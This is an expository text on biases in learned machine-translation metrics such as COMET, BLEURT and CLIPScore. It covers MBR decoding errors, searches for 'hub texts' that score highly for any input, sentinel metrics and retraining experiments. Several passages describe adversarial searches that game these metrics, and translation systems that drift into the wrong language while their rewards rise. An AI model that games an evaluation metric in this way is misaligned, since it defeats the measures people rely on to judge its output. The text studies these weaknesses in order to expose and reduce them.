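A program can easily count number errors, but people have to read the translations to find out whether MBR decoding also selects other kinds of error. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro produce 128 samples per sentence and selected among them with various metrics. They then paid raters to mark errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. Their baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token and uses no metric.

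Selecting translations with a single learned metric did not generally improve on the baseline. Raters judged the Chinese-to-English translations chosen by MetricX significantly worse than greedy ones, although other learned metrics scored them significantly better. The loss was mostly in accuracy. In one example, a seller tells a customer that a parcel has not been sent yet and can go out in the afternoon. In the translation chosen by MetricX, the seller does not have the item in stock. Raters gave this translation 11 error points and the greedy one 1, but MetricX and xCOMET both scored the wrong translation higher.

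Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen by MBR decoding. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came from better fluency and style. Recent language models already write fluently, so MBR decoding has less to improve and the metric's errors matter more. They also checked whether the results were worse for speech transcripts and social media posts, which are scarce in the metrics' training data, and found no clear effect of text type. This is weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliar kinds of text cause the problem, but other gaps in the training data could still contribute.

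Raters judged translations selected by their average rank under several metrics to be better than those from greedy decoding. The likely reason, as with the combined metrics in MRT, is that different metrics overrate different bad translations. Kovacs and colleagues give the same explanation.

### Searching beyond the system's own outputs

MBR decoding can only select from the translations a system produces. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, removed that limit with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It starts from 40 translations of a sentence. Over 300 rounds, it combines parts of them, swaps in other words at random, and keeps the versions that a chosen metric scores highest. They ran it on 150 Czech sentences translated into English and counted how often the chosen metric's score rose while the score from UniTE, which the search did not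 use, fell.

This failure occurred for 38 per cent of the sentences with COMET, 75 per cent with BLEU, and 95 per cent with a reference-free version of COMET. When the search used the reference-free version, the correct translation "Model was killed by chef" became "Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier", because that version gave high scores to rare words, added names and added adjectives. The percentages are rough, since even a very small fall in the UniTE score counted as a failure and no people rated the results, but the ranking is still informative. The learned metric with a reference failed less often than BLEU. The two versions of COMET agree about equally well with human ratings of ordinary translations, and the difference between them appeared only under search.

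### Hubness

The most extreme search looks for a single text that scores well for every source, like the hotel text found with BLEURT. Researchers who do this draw on hubness, a property of spaces with many dimensions in which a few points lie close to very many others. For a set of points, let

Nₖ(x) = the number of points that have x among their k nearest neighbours

The average of Nₖ is always k, because every point has exactly k nearest neighbours. A hub is a point whose Nₖ is much larger than k.

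Hubs arise because distances between points become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025), in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, illustrate this with random points drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. In 3 dimensions, some pairs are close together and others far apart. In 300 dimensions, nearly all distances are around 25 and none is below 20. The expected distance between two points is about √(2d) in d dimensions, or 24.5 for d = 300, but each point is only about √d, or 17.3, from the centre. A point at the centre is therefore nearer to every other point than those points are to one another, even though it has nothing particular in common with any of them.

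Hubs can arise from word frequency in the data as well as from geometry. Nielsen and colleagues also examined how language models predict the next token, treating more probable tokens as nearer. They prove that distances do not even out under this measure, yet they found strong hubs in all five models they tested. In every model and dataset, at least one token was among the ten most probable continuations for more than 10,000 of 50,000 text fragments. These hubs were common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, and they were often correct. When the model Pythia predicted a hub, it was right 39 per cent of the time on one dataset, compared with 28 per cent for other tokens. A hub in a metric could likewise come from the shape of the embedding space or from what was common in training, and finding the hub does not show which is the cause.

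### A hub text for COMET

Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, searched for one text that COMET-22 would score highly for any source and reference. In symbols, they wanted

h* = the text h with the largest Σ S(h; x, r)

where S is the COMET score and the sum runs over all pairs of a source x and a reference r in a test set. Nobody can try all possible texts. They first ignored the text altogether and adjusted the hypothesis vector freely until the score was as high as possible, and then looked for real texts that scored well. The search used data from the 2023 translation competition, and they tested the results on data from 2024. For comparison, they scored the output of M2M100, a general translation model with 418 million parameters, which translated each sentence individually.

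| Hypothesis | COMET, English to Japanese | chrF | COMET, English to German | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M2M100's translations | 71.4 | 21.4 | 66.0 | 46.6 |
| Free vector, not tied to a text | 91.1 | none | 97.1 | none |
| Fluent text from the middle of the search | 61.3 | 4.2 | 46.6 | 16.3 |
| Final hub text | 79.1 | 2.7 | 67.8 | 12.6 |

The final hub text for Japanese is a meaningless jumble of Japanese, Chinese, Czech, Burmese and Thai. It still outscored M2M100 by almost 8 points on sentences that the search had not used. In German the margin was under 2 points. The Japanese text's scores also varied less from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 6.9 points against 15.4 for M2M100.

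Good systems score much higher than M2M100. In the 2023 competition for English to Japanese, the leading entries scored 87 to 88. The hub text would have scored 83.1, ahead of six real entries, although it had an advantage because the search had used the same sentences. Such scores could have practical consequences, since the organisers used COMET in 2024 to help decide which systems human annotators would rate. The hub text's success also depends partly on the target language. The Japanese hub text scored between 60 and 64 on three other translation directions, always below M2M100.

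The hub text suggests one reason COMET did not collapse when Yan and colleagues trained translation systems against it. Their MRT runs could only reinforce candidates that the translation system produced, and an ordinary system is unlikely to produce a jumble of five languages. A metric can therefore pass a training test despite a severe weakness if the system being trained never produces the texts that would expose it.

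### Hub texts for image captions

The same researchers then turned to CLIP, a type of model that places images and texts in one shared embedding space. CLIPScore uses it to judge an image caption without any reference caption:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × cos(caption, image), or 0 if the cosine is negative

This formula gives the best possible hub without a search. Let m be the average of the image vectors, each first scaled to length 1. For a text vector t, also of length 1, the average cosine over all images is the inner product t·m. This is largest when t points in the same direction as m, where it equals the length of m. *One Single Hub Text Breaks CLIP* (Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai, 2026) therefore shows that the ideal hub is the average image vector, scaled to length 1.

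They looked for a separate text near that average for each of ten versions of CLIP. They tuned the texts on images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and tested them on other MSCOCO images and on nocaps, a different kind of collection. The table gives results for four versions. The win rate is the share of images for which the hub text outscored a caption written by a person.

| Version of CLIP | Human captions, MSCOCO | Hub text, MSCOCO | Win rate, MSCOCO | Win rate, nocaps |
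|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, base size | 0.759 | 0.842 | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| LAION, ViT-H | 0.771 | 0.825 | 65.9% | 35.4% |
| Apple, DFN5B at higher resolution | 0.837 | 1.023 | 90.0% | 41.1% |
| AltCLIP | 0.635 | 0.643 | 52.1% | 51.8% |

The hub text had a higher average score than the human captions for all ten versions on MSCOCO and for five of them on nocaps. The Apple model did worst on MSCOCO, even though it agrees closely with human judgements of captions. Its hub text lost much of its advantage on nocaps because the two image collections have different averages.

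The hub text can outscore human captions without being very close to any image. The human captions' CLIPScore of 0.759 corresponds to a cosine of 0.30, and the hub text's 0.842 to 0.34. Even correct captions have low cosines because CLIP puts texts in one region of the space and images in another, which researchers call the modality gap. Deguchi and colleagues tracked the hub text during the search and saw it leave the cluster of texts and move towards the centre of the images.

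*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) reports a similar measurement for the model ImageBind, but with an altered image instead of a text. Images and their correct captions had an average cosine similarity of 0.311. An image altered to point towards the centre of all the captions had an average similarity of 0.392 with them, so on average it was closer to a caption than the caption's own image was. Such attacks worked much less well when both items were images. This difference may partly explain why a hub text can score higher than human captions under CLIP, while the COMET hub text only outscored a weak translation model, though the two metrics differ in many other ways.

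### The objection that gibberish is easy to filter

A meaningless text repeated a thousand times would not fool anyone who looked at it, and very simple checks would catch it too. The Japanese hub text has a chrF of only 2.7, a language model would give it a very low probability, and a program can count duplicates. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flags documents that turn up in a search system for far more queries than expected by chance. The tool also checks subject areas separately, because a document can be a hub for one subject without standing out overall.

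Deguchi and colleagues reply that people thought of filtering hub texts only after somebody had found one, and that developers already use COMET where nobody reads the texts, such as when cleaning large training datasets. For CLIP, they add that filtering out improbable texts would also remove good ones that contain technical terms or new words. They also note that the COMET search produced a fluent text along the way, which would be harder to detect. But that text scored 10 points below M2M100 in Japanese and 19 points below it in German, so it would not have ranked well.

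The errors found with MBR decoding provide a better answer. A sentence that has 1980 instead of 1970, or that describes an unsent item as out of stock, is fluent, occurs only once, and overlaps heavily with a correct translation, so no test for gibberish will catch it. These errors are less striking than a hub text, but they are the ones that appear in ordinary translations when a metric is used to select the output.

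### Embedding geometry or training data

A successful search proves that a metric has a weakness and gives a lower limit on how bad it is. Deguchi and colleagues changed one token at a time and kept the length fixed, so higher-scoring hub texts may well exist. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the metric is sound, as COMET's apparent good behaviour under MRT showed. Searches are less useful for explaining why a metric is weak, because they test one finished metric without varying its training data or design.

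There is a strong case that CLIP's score can be gamed because of the way the metric is built. Any score that averages cosines over a set of images has a best direction, and that direction's score depends only on how tightly the images cluster. The ten versions had different training data, and the researchers also found a hub text for SigLIP 2, a similar model trained with a different loss. But training determines how tightly the images cluster and how far the captions lie from them, so the formula alone does not explain why the hub beats a human caption.

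Closing the modality gap can fail as a remedy. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to classify images by comparing them with a text for each class, and shifted the images and texts towards each other by a fixed vector. A moderate shift often helped, but a larger one lowered accuracy and made CLIP assign too many images to a few classes. The shift adds a bonus to each class text's score that is the same for every image but differs between classes, so the shift itself favours some classes. Classes with a larger bonus were assigned more images, with an average correlation of 0.74 over ten datasets.

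The geometric argument does not apply directly to COMET, because COMET does not score by distance. The small network that computes its score also receives the hypothesis vector by itself, so a hypothesis vector can earn a high score almost regardless of the other texts. The free vector does this, scoring 91.1 and 97.1. But the network learned from the vectors of real translations, and its training data had no low rating for the free vector, so missing cases in that data probably matter as much as the design.

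The score drops sharply from the free vector to the best text (97.1 to 67.8 in German), which also suggests that COMET's encoder gives some protection. Either few texts produce vectors that score as high as the free one, or the search was not good enough to find them.

A metric can fail this way even if it doesn't pool each text into a single vector. BLEURT processes the hypothesis and the reference together, and it still has a universal translation.

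Deguchi and colleagues see a hint that CLIP's training data shaped its hub texts. The hub texts they print contain "photo" or "photographer", and such words are probably common in CLIP's training captions. This is weak evidence because every image in the test was a photograph, so the word fits all of them. Frequency in the training data does not seem to explain COMET's hub text for Japanese, which mixes five languages. The hotel text resembled many sentences in a translation corpus, but this mixture resembles almost nothing that COMET's developers could have collected. If the training data are at fault here, the problem is more likely to be something missing from them than something overrepresented.

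A change to the scoring rule could lower the scores of hub texts, whatever their origin. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) describes contrastive metrics, which compare a text's agreement with its own reference to its agreement with a reference for an unrelated task. A hub text agrees about equally with both, so it should gain almost nothing. But a translation with one wrong digit would still agree far better with its own reference, so its score would hardly drop.

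## What the metrics' training data contain and lack

The hotel text and COMET's hub text do not show whether the metrics' training data contain too much of something or lack something. To find out, other researchers have examined the ratings, trained simple scorers on parts of the data, or fed altered inputs to existing metrics.

Metrics trained by regression pick up distribution biases because of their squared-error loss. If a metric cannot distinguish the good translations in some group from the bad ones, it minimizes this loss by giving each translation the group's average rating. Anything that identifies the group, such as the language, the length or a recurring word, can then affect the score.

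### Skewed ratings

Ratings are skewed when they cluster in one part of the scale, or when their average differs between groups of translations. Zouhar and colleagues averaged WMT's DA ratings up to 2023 for each language direction, on a scale from 0 to 1. The averages range from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali. English to German averages 0.84 and English to Gujarati 0.51. A metric could therefore predict part of a translation's rating from the language direction alone.

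These averages may be accurate for the translations that people rated, since the competing systems were better in some languages than in others. They become a problem when a metric applies them to new systems. For example, a metric that has learned that translations into Gujarati are usually poor may underrate a good one.

*XQ-MEval* used GPT-4o to add major errors to human translations of the same English sentences into nine languages. Native speakers removed unsuitable errors, and the researchers combined the rest into translations with zero to five errors each. Metrics scored languages differently even at equal quality, and the scores fell at different rates across languages as the number of errors grew. Skewed ratings could cause these differences, but so could a pre-trained model that handles Lao or Sinhala less well than German, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

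Ratings can also be skewed within a single language pair. Sun, Guzmán and Specia (2020), in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?*, examined data from the 2018 and 2019 competitions for reference-free metrics. The ratings there measured how much a professional translator had to correct:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected translation

A score of 0 means the translation needed no changes, and the researchers capped the score at 1. Most translations in the 2019 data scored below 0.1. In the English-to-German test set, 15.8 per cent scored above 0.3, but a scorer built on BERT predicted such a score for only 2.3 per cent. It caught 14.5 per cent of these poor translations, which is also 2.3 per cent of the test set, so nearly all its warnings were correct, but it missed about six in seven. Missing poor translations is more dangerous under optimisation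 than a difference between languages, because a system can easily produce a poor translation.

### Scorers that see only part of the input

A translation's accuracy depends on how it relates to the source. A scorer given only the source can at best estimate how hard the sentence is to translate, and one given only the translation can assess its fluency but not its accuracy. In a partial-input test, researchers train a new scorer on one of these texts alone and measure how well it predicts the ratings.

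Sun and colleagues ran this test on eight datasets. The table gives the correlation between predictions and ratings when the scorer saw both texts (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none) and the percentage of that correlation remaining when the scorer saw only one. The older translation systems were statistical, built on tables of phrases, and the newer ones were neural.

| Dataset | Both texts | Source only | Translation only |
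|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, statistical | 0.697 | 62.0% | 81.2% |
| English to Czech, statistical | 0.609 | 88.2% | 96.1% |
| English to German, statistical | 0.597 | 71.2% | 100.3% |
| English to German, neural, 2018 | 0.456 | 92.5% | 88.4% |
| English to German, neural, 2019 | 0.423 | 94.6% | 90.5% |
| English to Latvian, statistical | 0.509 | 82.5% | 93.9% |
| English to Latvian, neural | 0.621 | 68.8% | 77.3% |
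| English to Russian, neural | 0.439 | 75.2% | 95.9% |

On five of the eight datasets, a scorer given only the translation reached at least 90 per cent of the full correlation. Repetitive text explains some of this. The English-to-German sentences came from information technology, and many had the form "Click X to go to Y". About 37 per cent of the German translations contained a double quotation mark, and 74 per cent of those had an HTER below 0.1. The German words for "click" and "choose" were similarly good signs of a low HTER. Such text is frequent, like the hotel reviews in the translation corpus, but it is in the scorer's own training data and comes with ratings.

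The test shows that the data offer a shortcut, but not that a metric with access to both the source and the translation uses it. To check this, Sun and colleagues paired translations with random sources and set every rating to 1, the worst value. They reported correlations near zero, but a correlation with a constant is undefined, so the result is hard to interpret as described.

Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022), in *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tested this more directly. They trained scorers on both the source and the translation and removed one only at test time. Their data came from a newer collection, drawn mostly from Wikipedia, that Sun, Guzmán, Specia and others had designed to avoid the old problems. For English to German, the correlation with DA ratings was 0.37 with both texts and 0.42 with the translation alone, so the source did not help. For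 English to Chinese, removing the source lowered the correlation only from 0.42 to 0.37. The Romanian-to-English scorer had the same design but got much worse when either text was removed. Its dataset contains many fluent translations with the wrong meaning, which a scorer cannot recognise without the source. The reliance on fluency therefore depends on the data as well as the architecture.

The human ratings had the same weakness. One of the researchers, a native German speaker, read 1,000 of the English-to-German translations and marked 145 as fluent but wrong in meaning. Under the guidelines, such translations should have scored below 70 out of 100. Raters gave more than half of them over 70, and the average was 81. A metric that reproduced these ratings perfectly would overrate the same translations.

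Behnke and colleagues then tried four ways of making the scorer use the source. The best was to train it on a second task, telling matching sentence pairs from randomly shuffled ones. For English to German, the correlation from the translation alone fell to −0.08, while the correlation from both texts rose to 0.42. For English to Chinese, the translation-only correlation fell to 0.13 and the correlation from both texts fell slightly to 0.40. A harsher method penalised the scorer whenever it could predict the rating from the translation alone. This also removed the English-to-German bias, but the correlation from both texts dropped to 0.21, probably because fluency is part of quality and the penalty discouraged the scorer from using it.

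The shuffled pairs gave the scorer examples of fluent text with the wrong meaning. Their success makes it more plausible that BLEURT overrated the hotel text because its training data lacked such pairs, although Behnke and colleagues did not test BLEURT.

### Sentinel metrics

In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) used the partial-input test to check WMT's metric rankings. They trained three "sentinel metrics", one given only the source, one only the translation and one only the reference. Each metric feeds its text to XLM-RoBERTa and predicts a rating with a small network on top. The training data were the DA and MQM ratings from 2017 to 2022. A fair ranking should place these metrics near the bottom.

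The results for Chinese to English in the 2023 competition depend heavily on which translations are compared. The first column below gives the correlation between metric and human scores over all translations at once. The second gives the average of the correlations computed separately for each source sentence. GEMBA-MQM is a metric that prompts GPT-4 to mark errors.

| Metric | All translations together | Translations of the same source |
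|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 | 0.421 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 | 0.201 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 | 0.000 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 | 0.434 |
| COMET | 0.396 | 0.364 |
| BLEU | 0.119 | 0.208 |

When all translations were compared together, the source-only sentinel beat COMET and GEMBA-MQM without access to the translations. It had learned which sentences tend to be translated badly. It gives every translation of the same source the same score, so it loses its advantage in the second column, which compares only translations of the same source. GEMBA-MQM, which was not trained on ratings, had nearly the same result in both columns and ranked near the top in the second.

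The sentinels' success shows that the ratings contain a shortcut and that one way of ranking metrics gives higher ranks to those that use it. Perrella and colleagues compared leading metrics' scores with the sentinels' to see whether those metrics use the shortcut. XCOMET-Ensemble correlated more strongly with the source-only sentinel (0.750) than with human ratings (0.650).

Even a perfect metric would correlate somewhat with the sentinel, since hard sentences get worse translations. But the human ratings correlate with it at only 0.540. Noise in the ratings lowers that figure, though random noise would have to make up about half of their variance to explain the whole gap between the human ratings and XCOMET. XCOMET therefore probably relies partly on how hard the source looks. XCOMET and the sentinel may also make similar mistakes for other reasons, since they have similar designs and share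 much of their training data, as Perrella and colleagues acknowledge.

Later studies found the same pattern in newer data. DiIanni and Deutsch's *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) ranked 26 metrics on English-to-German translations from the 2024 competition. When all translations counted together, the source-only sentinel came 13th and the translation-only sentinel 10th, just behind COMET-22. The paper's alternative measure takes the differences in score between translations of the same source, pools them over the whole test set, and correlates them with the differences in human ratings. It ranked the source-only sentinel last and the translation-only one 16th.

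In *Hindsight Quality Prediction Experiments in Multi-Candidate Human-Post-Edited Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026) tested source-only sentinels on about 6,000 English sentences, each with nine machine translations into French and one final version corrected by people. The sentinels predicted COMET scores fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.46. They hardly predicted how much editing separated a translation from the corrected version, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.16. Similarly, longer sentences had lower COMET scores but needed about as much editing per word as shorter ones.

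The researchers suspect that COMET has learned to treat length as a sign of poor quality. Another explanation is that longer translations contain more errors in total, and annotators who give each text a single score rate them lower as a result. The editing measure divides by length, so it would not reflect the larger total.

### Swapping the source or the reference

Researchers can also test how much a trained metric relies on an input by replacing that input. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026), in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, took good translations and replaced either the source or the reference with one from another sentence. For English to German, the average COMET score was 0.782 with the correct source and reference, 0.734 with the wrong source and 0.383 with the wrong reference. Across all language pairs, changing the reference had more than ten times the effect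 of changing the source. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) reports that COMET scores computed with randomly shuffled sources correlated at 0.979 or more with the normal scores.

This is consistent with the sentinel results, because a metric can detect that a sentence is long or difficult from its reference as well as from its source, and the reference-only sentinel did almost as well as the source-only one. One likely reason COMET mostly ignores the source is that its training data contain few cases where the source and reference disagree. The references are nearly always sound translations, so the source adds little that would reduce the training error, and the metric has had little chance to learn which one to rely on when they conflict.

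### When a partial-input test finds nothing

A partial-input test can also miss a shortcut. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this with SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They added one code word to each sentence, chosen so that the pair gave away the answer but neither word did alone. A model given both sentences could therefore get every answer right without understanding them, but a model given only one could not use the code.

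They found a milder case in the real data. A model that saw only the second sentence was right 70.1 per cent of the time. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6 per cent, so the model now solved 15 per cent of the examples it had previously got wrong. Knowing one extra noun, such as "camera", should not help anyone judge whether a boy is crying.

In translation, the ratio between the lengths of source and translation could be a shortcut of this kind. Only a full metric, which takes both texts as input, can calculate it. So even if neither a source-only nor a translation-only scorer can predict the ratings, the ratings could still have distribution bias.

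### Empty and wrong-language outputs

When the training data contain few or no examples of some kind of output, training does not determine how the metric scores it. The competition data consist mainly of genuine attempts at translation. Zouhar and colleagues think COMET's training data probably contained no empty translations, but they infer this from the metric's behaviour and do not count the cases.

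COMET-22 gave an average score of 0.335 to a file of empty lines submitted in place of English-to-German translations, compared with 0.837 for a real system's output. Under the DA guidelines, an empty translation should score 0. The scores for empty lines also varied with the source sentence, although every empty line is equally useless. Fluent German sentences on unrelated subjects scored 0.373, and the same sentences with their words shuffled scored 0.244.

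COMETKiwi scored empty lines higher in some translation directions. From German to English, empty lines averaged 0.537, and 8 of 550 real translations scored below an empty line for the same source. These scores are wrong, but a system would gain almost nothing by leaving lines empty, because nearly any attempt at translation scores higher.

Output in the wrong language is a more serious problem. Zouhar and colleagues took one system's translations of the same English texts into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese, and scored them with COMET-22 as if they were in one of the other two languages.

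| Output | Russian required | Ukrainian required | Chinese required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation in the required language | 0.853 | 0.832 | 0.862 |
| Translation in Russian | – | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Translation in Ukrainian | 0.797 | – | 0.644 |
| Translation in Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | – |
| Random fluent text in the required language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty line | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

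A Ukrainian translation lost only 0.056 points when the task required Russian. A Russian reader who knows no Ukrainian might understand some of it, but even Chinese scored higher than random Russian. The pre-trained model inside COMET probably contributes to this because it represents sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, which is useful for comparing a source with its translation. Training on ratings of wrong-language output could still have taught COMET to penalise it, because the reference shows which language is required. This would not work for COMETKiwi, which doesn't use a reference.

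Training runs against reference-free metrics show that translation systems can exploit this gap, something the scores alone do not show. Several of the systems drifted into the wrong language while their rewards rose.

### Length

Long translations without errors are another scarce case. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, define length bias as

bias(l) = average score of texts of length l − their real quality

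They tested six reference-free metrics on professionally corrected translations from English into ten languages, which they treated as free of errors. They took the first segment of each document, then the first two, and so on up to five. Adding correct text should leave the quality unchanged, but every metric gave lower scores to the five-segment passages in every language. On a 100-point scale, where one minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for COMETKiwi. Some of the drop may be deserved, since professional translations can contain small mistakes and longer passages can contain more of them.

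The researchers trace MetricX-24's penalty to the ratings. In passages built from WMT's rated data, the share of perfect translations shrinks as length increases, and so does the share that the metric predicts to be perfect. Perrella and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in XCOMET-Ensemble, which almost never gave scores above 0.9 to translations longer than 400 characters, although people rated many of them as perfect or nearly so.

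Skewed training ratings cannot fully explain length bias, however. The longer passages also got lower scores from general-purpose language models that Zhang and colleagues had prompted with a few examples but not trained on ratings. Qwen3-8B's scores dropped by 5.4 to 13.5 points, more than MetricX-24's. These prompted metrics list errors and add up the penalties, so each additional sentence is another chance to count an error that isn't there.

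A translation system cannot shorten its source, so it can exploit the penalty for long passages only if the metric also rates shorter translations of the same text more highly. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 1,759 pairs of translations, one shorter and one longer, that two professional annotators had judged equally good. A neutral metric would rate the shorter one more highly half the time. For translation out of English, MetricX-24 did so in 56.4 per cent of cases and COMETKiwi in 50.4 per cent. For translation into English, the figures were 51.9 and 60.4 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted metric, favoured the longer translation in almost 60 per cent of cases. The bias towards shorter translations is much weaker and less consistent than the penalty for long passages. It is strongest for COMETKiwi from Japanese to English, where the metric favoured the shorter translation 76 per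 cent of the time. A system trained on that metric could plausibly learn to produce shorter translations.

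## Retraining metrics on altered data

An error in a metric can match a pattern in its training ratings without being caused by it. For example, COMET-22 may accept Ukrainian where the task requires Russian because its training ratings included no wrong-language output, or because its pre-trained model represents the two languages similarly. Inspecting the data cannot show which explanation is right. A more direct test is to change the training data and retrain the metric with the same design.

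This test also avoids a practical problem. Researchers rarely know a translation's exact quality, so they cannot easily measure a metric's error. But if one version of a metric learned from data D and another from altered data D′, and both score the same hypothesis h, the real quality cancels out:

error(h; D′) − error(h; D) = score(h; D′) − score(h; D)

If only the training data change, any difference between the retrained metrics comes from the data or from chance variation between training runs. The test is less conclusive about what causes weaknesses in existing metrics. If altered data create a weakness, then data can cause it, but the same weakness in a published metric may have another cause. If extra data remove a weakness, the original data did not necessarily cause it, because enough examples may compensate for a poor encoder.

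### Removing the best or worst ratings

Zouhar and colleagues trained a COMET model on each of several versions of the data, altering one translation direction at a time. For English to German, they kept either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated 75 per cent of the translations and left all other directions unchanged. They did the same for English to Chinese, then had every model score the same test translations.

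| Training data | Average score, English to German | Average score, English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 0.770 | 0.770 |
| German: top 75% only | 0.790 | 0.770 |
| German: bottom 75% only | 0.765 | 0.764 |
| Chinese: top 75% only | 0.783 | 0.789 |
| Chinese: bottom 75% only | 0.772 | 0.751 |

The metrics' scores rose and fell with the ratings in their training data. For Chinese, one model scored the same translations 0.038 higher than another did. By comparison, only about 0.01 separated the leading English-to-Japanese entries in the 2023 competition. Dropping the best German translations from the training data had little effect, perhaps because most German ratings are high and the average depends more on the few low ones.

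Changing the training data for one translation direction sometimes affected the score for the other. Without the worst Chinese translations, the German score rose to 0.783, but removing the worst German ones left the Chinese score unchanged. Some spillover is plausible because COMET uses one network for all languages. However, Zouhar and colleagues give only one figure per training set, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

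The experiment shows that skewed ratings can shift a metric's scores, but a translation system cannot exploit a shift that affects every translation into its target language equally. A metric would be dangerous if it were trained on few bad translations and therefore overrated bad ones more than good ones, and average scores cannot reveal this.

Sellam and colleagues had earlier run a harsher test that did measure ranking. They selected mostly low-rated translations from a set of 5,344 to train BLEURT and mostly high-rated ones to test it, and increased the skew step by step. When they skipped BLEURT's training on artificial sentence pairs, its agreement with human ratings fell below BERTScore's at a moderate skew and below BLEU's at a stronger one. With the artificial pairs, BLEURT fell behind only at the most extreme setting. That setting left 11.9 per cent of the training ratings, so the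 smaller dataset may explain some of the decline.

### A year tag as a planted cue

In a second experiment, Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET on data containing a cue that a translation system could reproduce. They put the year of the competition in front of each rated translation, as in "2020 Fire prevented from spreading". Systems had improved over time, so the year helped predict the rating. At test time, they put the same year in front of every translation in the test set, then repeated this with other years.

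| Tag | Average score of the test set | Average rating in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.736 | not in training |
| 2019 | 0.737 | 0.721 |
| 2020 | 0.744 | 0.735 |
| 2021 | 0.749 | 0.749 |
| 2022, 2023 and 2025 | 0.747 each | not in training |
| 2024 | 0.739 | not in training |

COMET scored the same translations 0.012 higher with "2021" in front of them than with "2019". This increase is 43 per cent of the difference between the two years' average ratings. COMET could presumably predict the rest from the translations themselves, which were better in 2021.

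The tag shows how a bias in the training distribution can become an exploitable weakness. The year correlates with the ratings, so rewarding it reduces the squared error in training. The tag is also part of the hypothesis, which the translation system controls. If a few of a system's candidates began with "2021", MRT would tend to make that opening more common, even though it doesn't improve any translation.

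The researchers acknowledge that the setting is very artificial. Real translations carry no such label, and the label here was easy to learn because it always had the same form and position. The gain is small, and an ordinary COMET model would probably treat a stray year as an error. Every tag later than 2021 scored below 2021, and 2024 scored only 0.739, although Zouhar and colleagues say that the metric predicts further improvement for future years.

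They suggest that someone could raise the scores of biomedical translations by disguising them as news, but they did not test this. The closest naturally occurring example may be the quotation marks that Sun and colleagues found in software instructions, which predicted a good rating but did not improve the translation.

Google's newest metric deliberately uses a similar effect. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) labels the metric's input with the kind of human score it should predict. With this label, one model predicted two kinds of rating about as well as separate models did. The label is harmless because the person running the metric supplies it, so the translation system cannot change it.

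### Adding wrong numbers to COMET's training data

Amrhein and Sennrich found through MBR decoding that COMET barely penalises wrong numbers and names, and they suspected that such errors were too rare in its training data. To fix this, they altered the data. They took the rated translations between German and English from 2017 to 2019 and made a damaged copy of each one that contained a number or a name. A program added, removed or replaced a digit or letter, or replaced an entire number.

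The researchers gave each damaged copy the original's rating minus a fixed penalty. They trained three versions of COMET, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the scale of standardised ratings. They trained each version on about 61,000 damaged copies and 640,000 original examples. The table shows how much each change lowered the score of a German-to-English translation. The researchers had not added the last four kinds of change to the training data.

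| Change to the translation | Original COMET | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.152 | 0.305 |
| Whole number replaced | 0.064 | 0.082 | 0.312 | 0.547 |
| Whole name replaced | 0.122 | 0.127 | 0.197 | 0.267 |
| One letter of a noun replaced | 0.270 | 0.242 | 0.347 | 0.394 |
| Whole noun replaced | 0.320 | 0.287 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
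| Source text copied | 0.593 | 0.778 | 0.471 | 0.306 |

The smallest penalty had almost no effect, but the largest had a strong one. A misspelled noun had lowered the score 11 times as much as a wrong digit, and now lowered it 1.3 times as much. From English to German, the ratio fell from 16 to 1.3. On average over all the changes tested, errors in numbers now lowered the score more than errors in nouns. Replaced names also lowered the score more than before, although the added data contained no such errors.

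The improvement was smaller when the researchers used the retrained metric to choose translations. They used an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, to measure how well the numbers in each chosen translation matched those in the source. Even human translations scored only about 93, because the scoring program counts "fifteen" for "15" as a mismatch.

| How the translation was chosen | F1 for numbers, German to English | F1 for numbers, English to German |
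|---|---|---|
| MBR with original COMET | 90.34 | 89.14 |
| MBR with retrained COMET (penalty 0.8) | 92.65 | 90.17 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 |
| Beam search, no metric | 95.91 | 95.73 |

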